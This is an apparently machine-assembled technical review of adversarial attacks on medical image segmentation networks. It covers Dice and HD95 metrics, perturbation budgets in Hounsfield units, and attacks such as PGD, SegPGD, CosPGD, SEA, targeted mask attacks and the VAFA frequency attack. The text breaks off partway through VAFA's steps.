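# Adversarial robustness of medical image segmentation networks: attacks, defences and the evidence for each

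## How segmentation networks work and how an attack on them is measured

Medical image segmentation divides a scan into labelled regions. A person or a computer program assigns every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) to an organ, a tumour or the background, and the full set of labels is called the segmentation mask. Clinicians use masks to measure tumours, plan operations and aim radiotherapy. In *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that an experienced radiologist takes 20 minutes to outline a pancreas on CT by hand, while their neural network takes about four.

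An attacker can make a segmentation network produce a badly wrong mask by altering the scan in a deliberately chosen way that is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered scan an adversarial example. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, think financial gain, for instance through insurance fraud, would be the biggest incentive for a real attacker. Researchers mostly use the attacks as stress tests.

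Attacks of this kind were first found in image classification, where Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that small pixel changes could switch the label a network gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues soon published a fast way to compute such changes. Xie and colleagues extended the idea to the segmentation of natural images in 2017, and in 2018 Paschali and colleagues ran Xie's code against medical networks, including one that segmented the whole brain. In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) presented their work on skin lesions and the optic disc as the first of its kind. Dong and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey, although its table lists Paschali's segmentation attack under 2018. The 2019 attack was new because it let the attacker choose the false mask.

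### From scan to mask

A segmentation network takes an array of image intensities and outputs a probability for each possible label at every voxel. The mask assigns each voxel its most probable label. Most medical networks are based on the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in 2015. Its encoder applies small filters to the image and shrinks it in steps, so each later step covers a wider area in coarser detail. Its decoder enlarges the result back to full resolution. Shrinking discards the fine detail needed to locate boundaries precisely, so skip connections carry that detail from each encoder step directly to the decoder step of the same resolution.

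Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the true mask. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each weight. An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and changing the voxel intensities instead.

The CT volumes in one public pancreas dataset measure 512 × 512 voxels by 181 to 466 slices, or roughly 47 to 122 million voxels, which is too many for a 3D network to process at once in a graphics card's memory. Li and colleagues therefore trained on cubes of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used cubes of 96 × 96 × 96. At test time, the network processes the scan in overlapping cubes (overlapping by half their width in Malik's case), and the software averages the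 predictions in the overlaps. An attack on a whole scan has to account for this, because a voxel in an overlap enters the network several times with different surroundings. Li and colleagues computed the gradient for each cube separately and averaged the gradients in the overlaps, as with the predictions.

### Why a mask is a different target from a label

A classifier assigns one label to each image, and an attack succeeds when it changes that label. A segmentation network labels every voxel, so a single perturbation has to change thousands of labels at once. Each label depends on a neighbourhood of the scan, and these neighbourhoods overlap, so a change in intensity that pushes one voxel towards the wrong label may push the next one back towards the right label. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that because the attack's gradient is a sum over many pixels, its step size is harder to tune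 than in classification.

There is also no natural threshold for a successful attack on a segmentation network. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, had to choose one because they adapted a suite of classification attacks to 3D scans, and every attack in the suite needed a test for success. They counted an attack as successful if the Dice score fell below half the network's average on unaltered scans for the same task. That convention is workable, but a surgeon planning around a blood vessel might consider a much smaller error a failure. Malik and colleagues use no threshold and report the average fall in score. A percentage labelled "attack success rate" can therefore mean the share of scans that fell below a threshold in one paper and the mean number of points lost in another.

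### Measuring the damage: Dice and HD95

The Dice score measures overlap. If P is the set of voxels in the predicted mask and Y the set in the true mask, then

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ Y| / (|P| + |Y|),

where the vertical bars count voxels. A perfect mask scores 1 and a mask with no overlap scores 0. Many papers multiply by 100 and speak of Dice points.

The same number of voxel errors lowers the Dice score much more for a small structure than for a large one. For example, a tumour of 100 voxels and an organ of 10,000 might both be segmented at a Dice score of 0.90, with predicted and true masks of equal size. The two masks then share 90 voxels for the tumour and 9,000 for the organ. If an attack removes 50 correct voxels from each predicted mask and adds 50 false ones, the tumour's overlap drops to 40 voxels and its score to 2 × 40 / 200 = 0.40. The organ's overlap drops to 8,950 voxels and its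 score to 2 × 8,950 / 20,000 = 0.895.

An average over structures can hide this, and including the background in the average can hide it further. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2023) averages Dice over all classes including the background, which fills most of an abdominal scan and so tends to score well even when the organs are segmented badly. Its averages are not directly comparable with averages over organs alone.

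Dice also does not depend on where the errors lie. Fifty false voxels along the edge of a tumour lower the score by as much as fifty in the opposite corner of the abdomen. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) measures how far the predicted boundary is from the true one. It uses the distance from every point on each boundary to the nearest point on the other. The largest of these distances is the ordinary Hausdorff distance, which a single stray voxel can determine. HD95 takes the 95th percentile instead, which excludes the largest 5% of distances. A lower HD95 is better. If an attack erases a structure completely, there is no predicted boundary to measure, and the evaluator has to pick a substitute value or leave the scan out.

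Dice and HD95 can rank attacks in opposite orders. Malik and colleagues attacked six networks on BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that adjusts voxel intensities over many small steps, lowered Dice by 41.3 points on average and raised HD95 by 74.8. An attack on the frequency content of the scans lowered Dice more, by 56.2 points, but raised HD95 less, by 64.8. PGD would produce this pattern if it scattered false regions far from the organs, and Li and colleagues saw many false positives in their own gradient-based attacks on pancreas segmentation.

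### Measuring the perturbation: norms and budgets

An attacker free to change a scan at will could simply replace it with another patient's, so every experiment limits the change. Write δ for the perturbation and δᵢ for the change at voxel i. Two measures of its size are common:

- The l-infinity norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change at any single voxel.
- The l2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

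The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of the perturbation's norm. Under an l-infinity budget, every voxel may change by up to ε, and a strong attack often changes all of them by most of that amount. An l2 budget allows large changes to a few voxels. The attack of Ozbulak and colleagues keeps the l2 norm low, at 3.88 on average for skin images with intensities between 0 and 1, but its largest single-pixel change averages 0.16, about five times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 (0.031). The l2 norm also grows with the number of voxels, so small changes can add up to a large value. Changing every voxel of a 96 × 96 × 96 cube by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 29.5.

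The budget of 8/255 comes from photographs, which store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. CT scanners record something else: Hounsfield units (HU), a physical scale on which water is 0 and air about −1000. Before a scan reaches a network, software clips the values to a window and stretches the window to a fixed range. *CT-VDETR* (2026), a system for detecting injuries on CT, uses the standard formula

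I_norm = (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

with a window from −100 to 300 HU. One unit on the new scale is then 400 HU, and 8/255 of it is 12.5 HU.

Other windows give different conversions to HU. *Cats* (2022), a segmentation network, clips BTCV to −175 to 250 HU and rescales it to between 0 and 1. *Building Universal Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis with Spatially Adaptive Networks* (2023) uses the same window but rescales to between −1 and 1, so adding 8/255 to the rescaled values changes the scan by half as many HU. *UniPro* (2026) uses different windows for different datasets and rescales each scan to 0–255. None of these papers studies attacks, but they show how much the conversion varies among published pipelines.

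| Pipeline | Window (HU) | Rescaled range | What 8/255 means in HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building Universal Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis with Spatially Adaptive Networks* | −175 to 250 | −1 to 1 | 6.7 |
| *CT-VDETR* | −100 to 300 | 0 to 1 | 12.5 |
| *Cats* | −175 to 250 | 0 to 1 | 13.3 |
| *UniPro*, liver scans (LiTS) | −200 to 250 | 0 to 255 (budget of 8) | 14.1 |
| *UniPro*, abdominal scans (BTCV) | −991 to 500 | 0 to 255 (budget of 8) | 46.8 |

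The values in the last column are calculated from the windows, and the one for *UniPro* assumes that the scan fills its window. They vary sevenfold. Soft organs in the abdomen often differ from one another by only a few tens of HU, so a change of 47 HU is large for them but one of 7 HU is not. Two robustness figures "at 8/255" may therefore come from quite different tests.

Li and colleagues are unusually clear about the scale of their attack budget. They set it at 3% of a 340 HU window, or about 10 HU, and their strongest attack within it reduced the Dice score from 87.8% to 2.0%. Daza and colleagues rescale each scan by its mean and standard deviation and quote ε = 8/255 without stating which scale it refers to. MRI intensities have no physical unit and depend on the scanner and its settings, so an MRI budget is only a fraction of the range produced by preprocessing.

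### Measuring what a person would notice

Norms are poor guides to visibility, since the eye picks up a faint regular pattern on a smooth liver more easily than a stronger change in a busy region. Two other measures are meant to reflect visibility more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window in average brightness, contrast and the correlation between their patterns, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network trained on photographs and compares the internal features. LPIPS was originally defined as a distance, with lower values for more similar images, but Hanif and colleagues and Malik and colleagues report it the other way round. Hanif and colleagues also include SSIM in an attack, as a term that favours perturbations that leave the scan's structure intact.

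Both measures are substitutes for a human observer. A high score on a measure developed for photographs does not establish whether a radiologist would notice something odd, because radiologists look for the faint differences that lay viewers overlook.

### Worst case, random noise and a new scanner

Segmentation networks can cope with random noise even when an adversarial change of 8/255 destroys their masks. Hanif and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, on a 0–255 scale, to abdominal CT scans, and the Dice score of one network, UNETR, fell from 74.3 to 73.9. PGD with a budget of 8 lowered it to 50.8, although by LPIPS the PGD images were closer to the originals (95.3, against 91.1 for the noise). In Malik's experiments on BTCV, noise lowered the Dice score by an average of 0.7 points and PGD lowered it by 41.3.

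A first-order approximation explains why a computed perturbation raises the loss more than random noise of the same size. A small perturbation changes the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient and δᵢ the perturbation at voxel i. An attacker gives every δᵢ the size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so all the terms add up, whereas with random signs they mostly cancel. If the gradient had equal size at all n voxels, the computed perturbation would raise the loss by √n times the typical effect of the random noise, or about 940 times for a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. The true factor will differ because real gradients are uneven and real networks are not linear, but this cancellation is why good results on noisy scans are weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

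A third kind of change comes from the scanner. A different manufacturer, dose, slice thickness or reconstruction setting can shift intensities and texture across the whole image, often by far more than ε at many voxels. Nobody has computed this shift to harm a particular network, but it may still degrade the masks. It will also happen routinely, whereas Li and colleagues concede that adversarial examples may occur only rarely in real data. A worst-case score therefore does not estimate how often a network will fail in a hospital. Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to scanner changes, or vice versa, and a trial on scans from several hospitals measures something different from a trial under attack.

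### What the attacker knows and wants

A result under attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute exact gradients. This is the hardest test for the network and also the easiest to run, because researchers attack their own copy. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. An attacker who can submit scans and read the outputs can mount a query attack, for example by estimating the gradient from how the output shifts when the input changes slightly. An attacker without that access can mount a transfer attack, computing a perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and hoping it also works on the target. Terminology varies. Malik and colleagues call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", while Dong and colleagues call the transfer setting "no-box" and add a "gray-box"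 class, in which the attacker needs the target only while training a generator of perturbations. An attacker can also use knowledge of the imaging method instead of gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) presents a black-box attack that concentrates noise at the edge of the nodule, imitating the speckle that ultrasound images always contain.

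How well a defence appears to work depends on whether the attacker knows about it. Suppose a hospital filters every scan before segmentation. A perturbation computed against the network alone may not survive the filter, which would make the defence look successful. An adaptive attack treats the filter and network as one system and computes a perturbation that works after filtering. In classification, this difference has often determined whether a defence was judged effective. Ozbulak and colleagues note that later studies found numerous proposed classification defences ineffective.

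Attackers also differ in what they want the predicted mask to look like. An untargeted attack only has to make the mask wrong. Xie's early method tried to make every pixel wrong, and Ozbulak and colleagues object that the result is easy to spot because no organ has such a shape. Their own targeted attack makes the network predict a chosen mask, which they took from another image in the same dataset so that the outline would look plausible. Success is then measured by high overlap with the attacker's mask rather than by a low Dice score against the true one. A targeted attack can be more dangerous even when it lowers the Dice score less, since a clinician may notice a fragmented outline at a glance but accept a smooth one in the wrong place.

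## Attacks computed with full access to the network

White-box attacks all start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the voxel intensities. They differ in how often they recompute the gradient and in how they combine the errors of many voxels into one loss. Both choices affect the result so strongly that a network can appear robust only because the attack was weak.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues published for photographs is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

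x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the scan, θ the network's weights, y the true mask and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one value per voxel, and the sign function reduces each value to +1 or −1. Every voxel's intensity therefore changes by the full budget ε, even where the gradient is tiny. An l-infinity budget limits each voxel's change separately, so changing some voxels less would not let the attacker change others more.

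The gradient describes the loss only close to the original scan. Once all the voxels have moved, the direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer raise it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the scan, usually with some random noise added within the budget.
2. Run the current version through the network and compute the gradient of the loss.
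3. Move every voxel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any voxel that has moved further than ε from its original value, and any that has left the valid intensity range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The update is xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y))), where "clip" stands for step 4. With a single step of size ε and no random start, PGD is the same as FGSM. *Adversarial Heart Attack* (Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) used 100 steps of size ε/20 on chest X-rays. A voxel that always moved the same way would reach its limit after 20 steps, leaving 80 for corrections. Each extra step adds computing time because it needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

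### Which loss to raise

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for this purpose. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label at voxel i, and N is the number of voxels, then

L_CE = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

The Dice score itself counts voxels and so has no useful gradient, but a "soft" version with probabilities in place of counts does. Write qᵢ for the predicted probability that voxel i belongs to an organ, and let yᵢ be 1 inside the true organ and 0 outside. Then

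L_Dice = 1 − 2 Σ qᵢyᵢ / (Σ qᵢ + Σ yᵢ).

When a scan has several organs, researchers usually compute this for each organ and average the results, so a pancreas counts as much as a liver. Cross-entropy weights every voxel equally, so large organs and the background make up most of the total.

An attacker can use a different loss from the one that trained the network. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, trained four U-Net variants to outline the stomach and bowel on MRI, using the sum of a Dice loss and a focal loss. Focal loss is cross-entropy with each voxel's term multiplied by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so training concentrates on the voxels the network gets wrong. They then attacked the networks using FGSM with ε = 0.009 on images scaled from 0 to 1. Plain cross-entropy gave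 a stronger attack than the training loss on all four networks. The most accurate network's Dice score fell from 0.80 to 0.47 with the training loss and to 0.38 with cross-entropy. Another network's score fell from 0.78 to 0.62 with the training loss and to 0.39 with cross-entropy.

The focal weighting probably explains part of this. A voxel with a 0.9 probability of the correct label gets a weight of 0.01, and a voxel with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.81. This helps training correct misclassified voxels, but an attacker needs to change the voxels that are still classified correctly. The study used one dataset and a single-step attack, so the consistent direction of its results matters more than the exact numbers.

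### Voxels that are already wrong

Plain cross-entropy has a milder form of the same fault. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) splits the loss into two sums, one over the pixels that the network still labels correctly and one over those it labels wrongly. A wrong pixel has a large loss that can keep growing because −log p has no upper limit, but raising it doesn't help the attacker, since the label is already wrong. During an attack, these pixels supply most of the loss and can dominate the gradient. Classification doesn't have this problem because each image has only one label.

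In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) derived how strongly each pixel influences the gradient by differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With two labels, this gradient has length √2 · (1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the pixel's true label. A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 therefore has a gradient of length 0.14, and a misclassified one with p = 0.01 has a gradient of length 1.40. Other things being equal, the misclassified pixel has ten times the influence of the correct one, even though the attack no longer needs to change it.

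SegPGD corrects this by weighting the two sums:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_correct Lᵢ + λ/N · Σ_wrong Lᵢ, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. In an attack of 20 steps, λ reaches 0.25 at step 11, so that a correct pixel then has three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the last step the weights are almost equal (0.525 and 0.475).

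Gu and colleagues found that leaving misclassified pixels out of the loss, as Xie's early method did, works poorly because some of them return to their correct label after a few steps. Fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 also did worse than the rising schedule, and the exact shape of the rise made little difference.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to SegPGD's sharp division between correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels. A pixel's weight jumps when its prediction changes from correct to incorrect or back, and the direction of the attack can fluctuate from step to step. CosPGD needs no schedule and multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label (written as 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other). This weight changes smoothly. With two labels, it is 0.99 when the correct label has a probability of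 0.9, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1.

The evidence that CosPGD is a stronger attack than SegPGD is mixed. Agnihotri and colleagues tested both on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share divided by the number that lie in either. IoU equals 1 for a perfect mask and is never higher than the Dice score. After 100 steps, PGD had lowered one network's mean IoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0. But Gu and colleagues had lowered the mean IoU of a separately trained network of the same design to 2.85% with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, so differences of a few points may come from the particular network or code. Croce and colleagues later compared SegPGD and CosPGD in 18 tests of 300 steps each, and CosPGD left more pixels correct in every test.

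### From AutoAttack to ensembles for segmentation

Since no single attack is reliably the strongest, evaluators often run several and keep the worst result for each image. In classification the standard collection is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. Daza and colleagues extended it to 3D medical segmentation in 2021. It has four parts:

- AutoPGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with a step size that adapts during the attack, so that the evaluator does not have to tune it.
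- AutoPGD-DLR is the same procedure with another loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. This compares the raw score of the correct label with that of its strongest rival and divides by the spread of the scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, by treating the boundary between two labels as if it were flat near the scan.
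- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen blocks of the scan and keeps the changes that make the output worse.

Daza and colleagues rewrote each attack to work on every voxel at once, and counted an attack as successful if it halved the clean Dice score. They ran the gradient-based attacks for five steps at budgets from 5/255 to 16/255 on the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of 2,633 CT and MRI volumes.

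AutoPGD-CE was a much stronger attack than ordinary PGD against the segmentation network ROG when it had been trained on unaltered scans. ROG's developers plotted its Dice score against the perturbation budget and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The area was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD-CE, so testing with PGD alone would have made the network seem considerably more robust than it was. The developers concluded that earlier work had most likely underestimated how vulnerable medical networks are.

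The other parts of the ensemble worked less well in 3D. FAB-T failed to find adversarial examples, possibly because a flat approximation of the decision boundary is poor when thousands of labels have to change together. Square Attack did find them, but it needed much more computation because a volume contains so many possible blocks. In practice, the 3D version of AutoAttack relied mostly on its two forms of AutoPGD, which ran for five steps each in the main experiments.

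Later ensembles use attacks built for segmentation, and their developers tested them on photographs. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues runs AutoPGD with three losses:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.
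- Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is already wrong.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's term by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

Gu's group had found masking inadequate, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it can make pixels flip back and forth. In their tests, however, it was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. The optimiser may account for the difference. SEA runs 300 steps on each loss, the first 90 at twice the permitted budget, the next 90 at one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 within it. At each reduction, the attack shrinks the perturbation to fit the new limit and continues. For the same number of steps, this almost always beat starting at the final budget, because an attack confined to a small budget from the start can get stuck.

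The history of one network shows how much the choice of attack matters. Xu and colleagues had trained it on a mixture of clean and attacked photographs, by a method called DDC-AT, and it appeared to be robust. Two other groups then attacked it at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Steps | Mean IoU left (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.9 | Gu and colleagues |
| PGD | 10 | 28.5 | Gu and colleagues |
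| PGD | 100 | 10.5 | Gu and colleagues |
| CosPGD | 300 | 3.2 | Croce and colleagues |
| SegPGD | 300 | 1.3 | Croce and colleagues |
| SEA | 3 × 300 | 0.0 | Croce and colleagues |

The network had no robustness at that budget, although it appears to have kept more than a third of its performance under attack, judging by the ten-step figure. SEA reduced its performance to 0.1% at a quarter of the budget.

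Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks, including those of SEA, against 22 adversarially trained networks. Under attack, networks trained on half clean and half attacked images labelled at most about 0.5% of pixels correctly. Networks trained only on attacked images did better, but much of their apparent robustness came from the background. On PASCAL VOC, they still labelled 39% to 48% of all pixels correctly under attack, but only 8% to 9% with background pixels excluded. No attack was the strongest against every network.

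In tests on photographs of streets and household objects, small objects were often easier to attack than large ones, and the usual averages hide this. If the same holds for medical scans, a network under attack could still outline the liver but miss a small tumour inside it. It may not hold, because tumours differ from the objects in those photographs in contrast as well as size.

Even a strong ensemble of gradient-based attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness, since some other attack might do more damage. A defence can make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making its segmentation masks any more stable, an effect called gradient masking. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, can reveal this, but SEA does not include one because nobody had yet built an efficient version for segmentation.

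### Six medical networks under voxel attacks

The widest comparison on medical volumes is the 2024 study by Malik and colleagues. They trained six networks from scratch on each of four datasets: BTCV (abdominal CT scans), AbdomenCT-1k (1,112 abdominal CT scans from several medical centres), ACDC (150 cardiac MRI images) and Hecktor (524 head and neck scans combining CT and PET, with outlined tumours). UNet and SegResNet are purely convolutional and build their output from small local filters. UNETR and SwinUNETR add transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the scan to one another. UMamba-B and UMamba-E do this with state-space layers, which need less computation than transformer layers.

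The budget was 8/255 for every attack on voxel intensities, with 20 steps for PGD and CosPGD. All the attacks worked by lowering the Dice score. The table gives the average loss over the six networks, in Dice points:

| Change to the scan | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1k | ACDC | Hecktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| FGSM | 21.9 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| PGD | 41.3 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 38.9 |
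| CosPGD | 41.3 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 38.8 |

Clean scores were mostly between 70 and 90, so PGD usually cut a network's score by more than half. On cardiac MRI, SegResNet's score dropped from 89.7 to about 20.

A weak attack can also rank networks in the wrong order of robustness. On cardiac MRI, UMamba-B lost the fewest points to FGSM, a one-step attack (15.7), and UNETR lost the most (43.2). Under PGD, a stronger attack, UNETR lost the fewest of all six networks (54.1), while UMamba-B lost 63.3. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that, on photographs, three steps of SegPGD ranked two networks in the opposite order to five or more steps.

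CosPGD improved on PGD by at most a few hundredths of a point in any of the four averages. A likely reason is that CosPGD compensates for the growing influence of wrong voxels in cross-entropy, whereas the attacks in this study used the soft Dice loss. That loss uses probabilities rather than their logarithms, so confidently wrong voxels contribute almost nothing to its gradient and the cosine weight has little to correct. Comparing the two attacks with cross-entropy on the same scans would test this explanation.

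PGD also raised HD95 more than CosPGD did on all four datasets. On AbdomenCT-1k, for example, the rises were 75.1 and 66.8. The size of the gap on BTCV is uncertain because Malik and colleagues report the rise for SegResNet under CosPGD as 18.6 in one table and 88.6 in another. CosPGD's average rise over the six networks is 52.2 or 63.8, depending on which figure is used, compared with 74.8 for PGD.

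An attacker could probably cause larger losses than these. On BTCV, PGD lowered UNETR's score by only about 25 points and SwinUNETR's by 23, while VAFA, a frequency attack with a different kind of budget, lowered them by 46 and 54. More steps might also help, although evidence from photographs indicates that they matter mainly against defended networks. Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on street scenes, and its mean IoU was 17.3% after 20 steps of PGD and 4.0% after 100. The same network design without a defence was at 0.6% after 20 steps. The medical study used neither SegPGD nor SEA, so its scores are best read as the robustness that remained under attacks that were moderately strong as of 2024.

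### Imposing a chosen mask

A targeted attack uses the same gradient in the opposite direction. The attacker replaces the true mask y with a false one, ỹ, and moves the voxels so as to lower the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, ỹ))).

Fischer, Metzen and their colleagues imposed chosen masks on photographs in 2017. For medical images, Ozbulak and colleagues developed the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack in 2019. It has no fixed budget and aims to reach the chosen mask with as small an l2 change as possible. Each round goes as follows:

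1. Run the current image through the network and compare its mask with the target mask.
2. Select the pixels whose label still differs from the target.
3. For those pixels only, add up the network's scores for the labels that the attacker wants, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image.
4. Multiply the gradient by a step size α and add it to the image.
5. Recalculate the step size as α = β · IoU + τ, where IoU is the current overlap with the target mask and β and τ are small constants.

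The selection in step 2 keeps the attack from changing the image for the sake of pixels that already have the desired label. But as the attack succeeds, fewer pixels contribute to the gradient. With a small fixed step the attack then stalls near the end, and with a large one it alters the image more than necessary. Increasing the step as the overlap grows solves both problems. With the largest β tested (0.00001, and τ a hundredth of that), the step grows about a hundredfold between no overlap and a perfect match.

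They tested each addition on 1,000 attacked images per dataset. When every pixel contributed in every round, the predicted mask's IoU with the target was only 47% for the optic disc in eye images and 43% for skin lesions. Selecting the pixels raised the IoU to 94% and 89%, and cut the l2 size of the perturbation on the skin images from 11.8 to 4.1. Adding the changing step size raised the IoU to 97% for the optic disc and left it at 89% for skin lesions, with slightly smaller perturbations in both cases. Pixel accuracy would have reflected these differences poorly, because the large background kept it at 94% for the optic disc even with the crudest version of the attack.

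These target masks were all plausible optic discs or lesions. Bortsova and colleagues tested whether an attack could also make a network produce a shape that no patient has. They trained a U-Net-like network to outline the heart, lungs and collarbones on chest X-rays, then used targeted PGD to make it outline the heart as a heart symbol. They kept the true outlines as the targets for the lungs and collarbones, because attacking the heart alone also ruined the masks around it.

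On 20 test images, attacks with a budget of 0.04 on an intensity scale from −1 to 1 made the predicted outline match a small heart symbol with an IoU of 97.8% and a large one with 95.2%. That budget is 2% of the intensity range, compared with 3.1% for the usual 8/255. Both scores were higher than the 87.3% the network achieved for the real heart on unaltered images. With half the budget, the IoU was 96.9% for the small symbol and 83.2% for the large one. One-step FGSM did not produce the symbol.

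Bortsova and colleagues infer that the network had not really learned the anatomical shape of the heart. But it had learned other regularities that limited the attack. When they tried to shrink a collarbone, the lung outline often closed in around it, although the target mask labelled that area as background. Large hearts sometimes did not extend into the dark lung fields. Enlarging the left lung to 1.8 times its size gave an IoU with the target of only 78.3%, and attempts to make the network label the air outside the body as lung mostly failed. An attacker can therefore redraw a boundary almost freely within tissue that looks right for the organ, but has much less freedom where brightness and texture do not match the false label.

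The perturbation also has to reach beyond the organ. Noise confined to a box around the heart did not produce the symbol, while noise covering the whole area that influences the network's labels for the heart worked as well as noise across the full image. The researchers judged the noise's visibility only at the default brightness and contrast, and they acknowledge that someone who adjusts those settings might notice it.

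Both targeted studies used 2D images and the U-Nets of their time, and their techniques have since found wider use. The targeted form of CosPGD replaces the abrupt selection of pixels with a gradual one, weighting each pixel by one minus its similarity to the target. The attacks' dependence on the network's weights proved harder to remove. When Bortsova and colleagues computed the perturbation for the heart symbol on a second network of the same design, trained on largely the same X-rays, the symbol did not appear in the original network's output at any perturbation budget.

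## Attacks on the frequency content of a scan

PGD and related attacks limit the change to each voxel. An attacker can instead alter the broad and fine patterns that make up the image. The main attack of this kind on medical volumes is the Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA), introduced by Hanif and colleagues in 2023. Like image compression, VAFA discards some of the image's information, but the information is selected to harm the network. It did much more damage than PGD on abdominal CT, but less than PGD on cardiac MRI and on head and neck tumours.

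### Describing a patch by its frequencies

VAFA relies on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image patch as a sum of fixed wave patterns. A patch of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels has 32,768 intensities, and the DCT replaces them with 32,768 coefficients, each giving the amount of one pattern in the patch. For a cubic patch with N voxels along each side, the coefficient of the pattern (u, v, w) is

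C(u,v,w) = a · Σ x(i,j,k) · cos[π(2i+1)u/2N] · cos[π(2j+1)v/2N] · cos[π(2k+1)w/2N],

where x(i,j,k) is the intensity at one voxel, the sum runs over all voxels and a is a scaling factor. The numbers u, v and w count the half-waves that fit across the patch in each direction. If all three are 0, every cosine equals 1 and the coefficient reflects the patch's average brightness. If u is 1, the pattern fades gradually from bright on one side to dark on the other. If u is 31 in a patch 32 voxels wide, it alternates between bright and dark at almost every voxel.

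Low frequencies carry the broad differences in brightness between organs, and their coefficients are usually large. High frequencies carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise, and their coefficients are mostly small. The inverse DCT recovers the original voxels from the coefficients without loss. JPEG compression uses the 2D DCT and saves space by rounding the coefficients coarsely, which removes detail that viewers rarely miss.

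### VAFA step by step

VAFA also rounds the coefficients, but it uses the network's gradient to decide how coarsely to round each one. The rounding follows a quantisation table, which holds one number per coefficient. The attack runs as follows:

1. Split the scan into cubic patches and give each patch its own table, with every value set to 1.
2. Apply the DCT to each patch.
3. Divide each coefficient by its table value, round the result to a whole number and multiply it by the table value again.
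4. Apply the inverse DCT and join the patches into an altered scan.
5. Run the altered scan through the network and compute the attack's objective, L = L_Dice − L_SSIM.
6. Raise or lower each table value by 1, following the sign of the objective's gradient with respect to that value.
7. Pull back any table value that has fallen below 1 or risen above a cap, q_max.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7, usually for 20 steps in total.

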